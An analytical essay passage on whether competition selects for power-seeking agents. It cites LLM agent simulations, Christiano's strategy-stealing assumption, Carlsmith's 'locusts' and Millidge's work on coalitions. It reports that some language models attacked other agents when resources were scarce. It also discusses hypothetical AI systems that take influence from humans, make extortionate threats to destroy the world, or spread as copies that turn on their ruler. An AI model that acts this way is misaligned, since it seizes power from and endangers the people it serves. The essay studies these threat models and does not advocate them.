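Some researchers now replace the students with AI language models. In a 2024 simulation called *Artificial Leviathan*, agents run by a language model had to survive in a world with limited resources. They fought at first, then agreed to obey a sovereign and lived in peace, as Hobbes says people should. In 2025 Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami placed several models in a simulated world where agents needed energy to stay alive. Agents often shared energy when it was plentiful, but some models attacked other agents when it was very scarce.

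Such simulations are easy to repeat, so researchers can change one condition at a time, such as the supply of food, and see how the agents respond. They are much weaker evidence about people, because language models learn from human writing that includes Hobbes and many stories about survival. A model that chooses a sovereign may be repeating a familiar plot. Researchers could check this by giving the same choices unfamiliar names, as Duffy and Kim did with their students, and by changing the payoffs so that choosing a sovereign no longer benefits the agents.

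## Does competition eliminate agents that want anything besides power?

The students in Duffy and Kim's experiment could switch from producing to stealing whenever stealing paid better. Agents that can't or won't adapt may lose ground to others, and over time this changes which kinds of agents are left. This is the basis of the selection argument, which is another route to premise 1. Agents may start with any goals, but those that spend resources on music or comfort grow more slowly than those that reinvest everything, so in the long run only agents that seek power remain.

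Suppose two agents start with equal resources and earn 5 percent on them each period. One reinvests all its earnings, while the other spends a fifth of its earnings on things it enjoys, so it grows at 4 percent. The ratio of the first agent's resources to the second's grows by a factor of 1.05/1.04 each period, so the first has about 2.6 times as much as the second after 100 periods and about 120 times as much after 500.

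The spender now has less than 1 percent of the total, but it still exists, and its resources have grown about 330 million times. It may not mind having a smaller share. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that an agent has much less to gain from competing for power if its returns from resources diminish quickly. A shrinking share hurts such an agent only if the leader can take what it has, or if there is no room left to grow.

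### From states to rats

Kenneth Waltz applied a version of the argument to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He compared states to firms in a market, where competitors either copy whoever does well or fall behind. He assumed only that states want to survive. He noted that states die much less often than firms, so most of the selection he described works through imitation. A kingdom that copies its neighbour's army and taxes can keep its own religion, so imitation may change a state's methods without changing its goals.

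In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) describes a harsher kind of selection. Rats arrive on an island with so much food that they have time to make art, then multiply until the island can feed no more than 10,000 of them. Rats that give up art to look for food now survive slightly more often, and eventually no artists are left. If half the rats are artists at first, and artists leave 99 surviving young for every 100 that the others leave, the number of artists falls below one after about 900 generations. Alexander thinks the same thing happens wherever competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value. Once they have all made the sacrifice, the advantage is gone and they are all worse off.

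This process needs time and a crowded world. If a period is a year, 500 periods ago was the early sixteenth century, and few families or states have kept the same habits for that long. But a digital mind that could copy itself every week would go through 500 periods in less than ten years, and its copies could soon fill the available space.

A bleaker version of the argument, which draws on Nick Land, applies it to competition inside an agent. Even a single ruler of the universe would have parts that compete to influence its decisions, and the parts best at gaining influence would tend to win, until the ruler valued only its own growth.

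The argument includes three claims that need separate evidence: power-seekers win, the winners value nothing but power, and they fight one another. The arithmetic supports only the first, and only if the other agents keep spending.

### Waiting instead of spending

An agent that wants to build concert halls could reinvest everything for 500 periods and build them afterwards. Until then it would grow as fast as an agent that wants only power, and an observer could not tell the two apart.

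In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) makes this idea precise. Suppose AI systems with goals unlike ours control 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI systems could use to influence the distant future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an equivalent one and decide later what to do with the influence. If humans split into 99 such groups, each should gain as much influence as the AI systems, so humans should keep about 99 percent of the total.

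Only agents that are patient enough will wait. With growth of 5 percent per period, giving up one concert hall now yields 1.05 next period, so an agent will wait only if it values a concert hall next period at least 95 percent as much as one today.

Agents don't have to give up all spending to keep up, however. The spender in the first example keeps falling further behind because its spending rises in proportion to its wealth. Suppose each agent starts with 100 units and the spender uses up 1 unit in the first period. If it continued to spend exactly 1 unit every period, its resources would fall to about 80 percent of the other agent's and stay near that level for good.

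Christiano discusses a similar case, in which AI systems devote everything to influencing the future and humans devote only a tenth of what they have. The AI systems might then end up with about 10 percent of the influence instead of 1 percent. He treats this as a one-time loss, which is right if people set aside a tenth of their wealth and let it grow untouched. But if they reinvest only a tenth of their earnings each year, they will keep falling behind.

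### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may not be able to build AI systems that pursue human goals, in which case they can't use the strategy of building a very capable AI. Some of the others would matter even if people could build such systems. Humans need food and clean air, so a rival that needs neither can threaten to release a plague. A group with 1 percent of the resources might also threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and people who want the world to survive can't credibly make the same threat.

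In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith looks for values that put an agent at a disadvantage even if it can build AI systems that serve it perfectly. For example, an agent may fall behind a rival because it refuses to lie or to make others suffer, or because it stops to think about what is good. The most extreme rivals he considers are "locusts", which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster, but an agent that wants to turn galaxies into paperclips would not, because it would have nothing left to make paperclips from.

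A small advantage in speed could matter a great deal. Suppose two civilizations spread in straight lines from different stars, and one is 1 percent faster. Each can pass through the other's territory. The slower one arrives first only at stars inside a sphere whose radius is about 50 times the distance between their starting points. The faster one gets everything outside that sphere, however far the universe extends.

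But the slower civilization can keep what is inside its sphere if defence is easier than attack. One commenter on the talk thinks there is roughly an 80 percent chance that defence is easier in space, so ignoring locusts would lose perhaps 20 percent of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence. He also concedes that his argument lets him pick the rival. It would be surprising if no possible goal had an advantage over ours, but this doesn't show that anybody will have such a goal.

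### Can an agent keep its goals while it grows?

An agent that postpones spending on concert halls must also still want them when the time comes. In 2026, defenders of Land's view argued that selection makes this unlikely. They accepted that a very intelligent agent could in principle have almost any goal, but argued that an agent understands its goal through concepts that change as it learns. "Paperclip" is not a category in fundamental physics, so an agent devoted to paperclips has to keep working out what counts as one. A rival that wants only greater intelligence avoids this work and may outcompete it.

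One reply is that an agent can value intelligence only as a means and benefit from it as much as an agent that values it for its own sake. Another is that an agent that wants to make paperclips needs to win only once, if it can then stop everyone else from competing. Defenders of Land's view answered that even a ruler without rivals has to guard against new threats, and so has to keep getting smarter. That may be true, but the ruler could become much smarter and still want to make paperclips.

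The argument about translation depends on whether the effort involved grows with the agent. If remembering what a paperclip is takes a fixed amount of effort, that effort becomes trivial as the agent grows, like spending 1 unit per period. If the agent has to check every decision against its goal, the effort grows too, and the gap between it and an agent that wants only power compounds. An agent that postpones its spending seems closer to the first case, since for most decisions it only has to consider whether they will bring more resources. It still has to protect its goal from accidental change, which Carlsmith lists as further work that an agent indifferent to such change would avoid.

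Human history is the best evidence we have, and it doesn't support the claim that the winners of competition value only power. Natural selection left people with desires for things other than descendants, such as cake, and many people now use contraception. Defenders of Land's view point out that these desires have changed as people learned more. For example, an urge to explore the next valley has become an interest in mapping the early universe. But this example counts against their view, because someone who studies the early universe for its own sake isn't seeking power.

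Selection also requires that goals pass from one generation to the next. Suppose every couple in a religious group has ten children, so each generation is five times as large as the last. If four out of five children leave the group, it doesn't grow. An AI system could copy its goals much more reliably than parents can pass on theirs, which would make this kind of selection stronger.

### Why one type may not take over

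So far each agent's growth has depended only on its own choices. If growth also depends on which other agents are present, selection can work quite differently. Suppose agents meet at random, each one always keeps the peace or always attacks, and the payoffs in the three earlier games determine how fast they multiply. Each cell gives the average payoff to peaceful agents first and to attackers second.

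| Game | 80% are peaceful | 20% are peaceful | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2.6, 3.6 | 1.4, 2.4 | Attackers take over |
| Assurance game | 3.4, 2.8 | 1.6, 2.2 | Whichever type starts above half takes over |
| Chicken | 2.8, 3.4 | 2.2, 1.6 | Half of each |

In chicken, each type does better when it is rare. Attackers thrive among peaceful agents but ruin each other once they are common. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. In a December 2025 keynote, the AI researcher Beren Millidge used it to criticize Alexander's argument. Plankton have lived under intense competition in a fairly uniform ocean for a very long time, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When a species becomes common, others gain by evolving ways to exploit its weaknesses. Organisms also have limited energy, so being very good at one thing leaves less energy for other things.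 Carlsmith similarly suggests that competitors in general may have no single ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land.

The plankton are good evidence against a single winner, but much weaker evidence that goals other than power survive. An ocean's thousands of species reproduce in different ways, but selection has shaped them all to reproduce. Similarly, a world could contain many kinds of power-seekers, some peaceful and some aggressive, but no one who cares about anything else, such as music.

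Rivals that can plan may also combine against a leader. Suppose the leader has 40 units and four others have 15 each. Together the four have 60, enough to stop it. If the leader grows at 5 percent per period and the others at 4 percent, they have about 42 periods before it is stronger than all of them combined. Millidge stresses the difference between being stronger than any single rival and being stronger than all rivals combined, and thinks coalitions matter most when a leader has reached the first point but not the second.

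Coalitions don't always form in time, because each potential member would rather let the others fight and the leading power can buy some of them off. European states eventually combined to defeat Napoleon, but the state of Qin had conquered all its major rivals in China by 221 BC. Even a successful coalition may have to fight a war to preserve variety.

### When competition rewards kindness

Millidge also argues that competition produced many of the values people fear it will destroy. A group whose members help each other can beat the same number of people acting alone. In his view, friendship and love evolved because they hold groups together, and anger evolved because it leads people to punish cheats.

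Peaceful agents can outgrow attackers in the prisoner's dilemma if they meet their own kind often enough. Attackers do better in the table against either type, so they grow faster when meetings are random. But peaceful agents will meet each other more often if they remember who cheated them and avoid those agents. If some share of an agent's meetings are with its own type and the rest are random, then with these payoffs peaceful agents grow faster once that share is above half.

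Markets can have a similar effect. In one of Alexander's examples, a coffee plantation under intense competition still has to make coffee that people like and offer conditions that workers will accept. He thinks this protection is fragile. Customers may not know that a pesticide is harming them, and once a robot can pick coffee more cheaply, the plantation has no commercial reason to please its pickers.

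*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that kindness can win if people are only 95 percent selfish. That wouldn't be enough in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where attacking gains a player 1 and costs the other 2. A player who gives the other's payoff 5 percent of the weight would still attack, but wouldn't if attacking gained only 0.1 and still cost the other 2. A little kindness therefore helps when the gain from attacking is small, but the reply also needs an explanation of why selection wouldn't remove the remaining 5 percent.

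Critics of Millidge's talk objected that cooperation can be useful without anybody caring about anyone else. An ally that cooperates only for its own benefit will betray you when that benefit ends. A company can keep its contracts and value its reputation without caring about the people it deals with. Others pointed out that people mostly cooperate with those of similar power, and that humanity's treatment of other animals is a discouraging precedent.

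Millidge accepts that these values depend on conditions, including roughly equal power, repeated meetings and limited ability to calculate. Following a simple rule against stealing takes less calculation than working out each time whether a theft would succeed, but a much more intelligent agent might do the calculation every time. Affection might survive even then, because someone who would keep a promise even when he would gain more by breaking it is a safer partner, and others have a reason to prefer him if they can tell him apart from a selfish one. Perfect enforcement would remove this advantage, since it would make the selfish partner equally safe.

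### Stopping the selection

Alexander's solution is a "Gardener", a single power that rules everything and protects human values. If it has no rivals, it can spend as much as it likes on art without falling behind. But human rulers have never been free of competition, because they depend on generals and officials who might replace them. Millidge thinks the difficulty of controlling such people has limited the size of empires. An AI ruler could send out copies of itself instead. Millidge compares a copy that starts working for itself to a cancer cell.

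A monopoly could last forever even though nobody can rule out such failures completely. If its chance of failure stays at one in a million each year, it has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years. If the chance is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year after that, it has about a 98 percent chance of lasting forever. The outcome depends on whether the ruler learns to prevent failures faster than new ones arise.

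A binding agreement could also stop the selection without giving anyone a monopoly. In the first example, a tax of just under 1 percent of wealth each period on the agent that reinvests everything would reduce its growth to 4 percent. However, premise 3 rules out an authority that could collect the tax. A coalition might collect it instead, but Alexander worries about rivals outside any such arrangement.

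Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably need firm limits on locusts, but he is frightened by what enforcing those limits could involve, such as control over who may reproduce or what kinds of minds may exist. A ruler with that much control might be a tyrant, or might prevent anyone from learning that the ruler was wrong. Carlsmith also doesn't assume that a world run by locusts would be worthless. Locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and if consciousness comes with such intelligence, their world would at least contain conscious beings.

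### Would the winners fight one another?

Even if power-seekers win and value nothing else, they would not necessarily fight, because agents that want resources have a reason to avoid destroying them. Carlsmith distinguishes arms races, which both sides would prefer to avoid, from conflicts with agents that like the race itself. Two paperclip makers could gain by agreeing not to burn galaxies, if each could trust the other, but a "locust" that wants to burn them would refuse.

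Frequent wars would undermine the advantage that helped other power-seekers win. Suppose agents that reinvest everything grow at 5 percent per period but fight each other every 11 periods, and each war destroys a tenth of their resources. Over 11 periods, their resources grow by about 54 percent. A peaceful agent that spends a fifth of its earnings on music, and so grows at 4 percent, does equally well. If the others fight more often, the peaceful agent outgrows them, as long as it can stay out of their wars.
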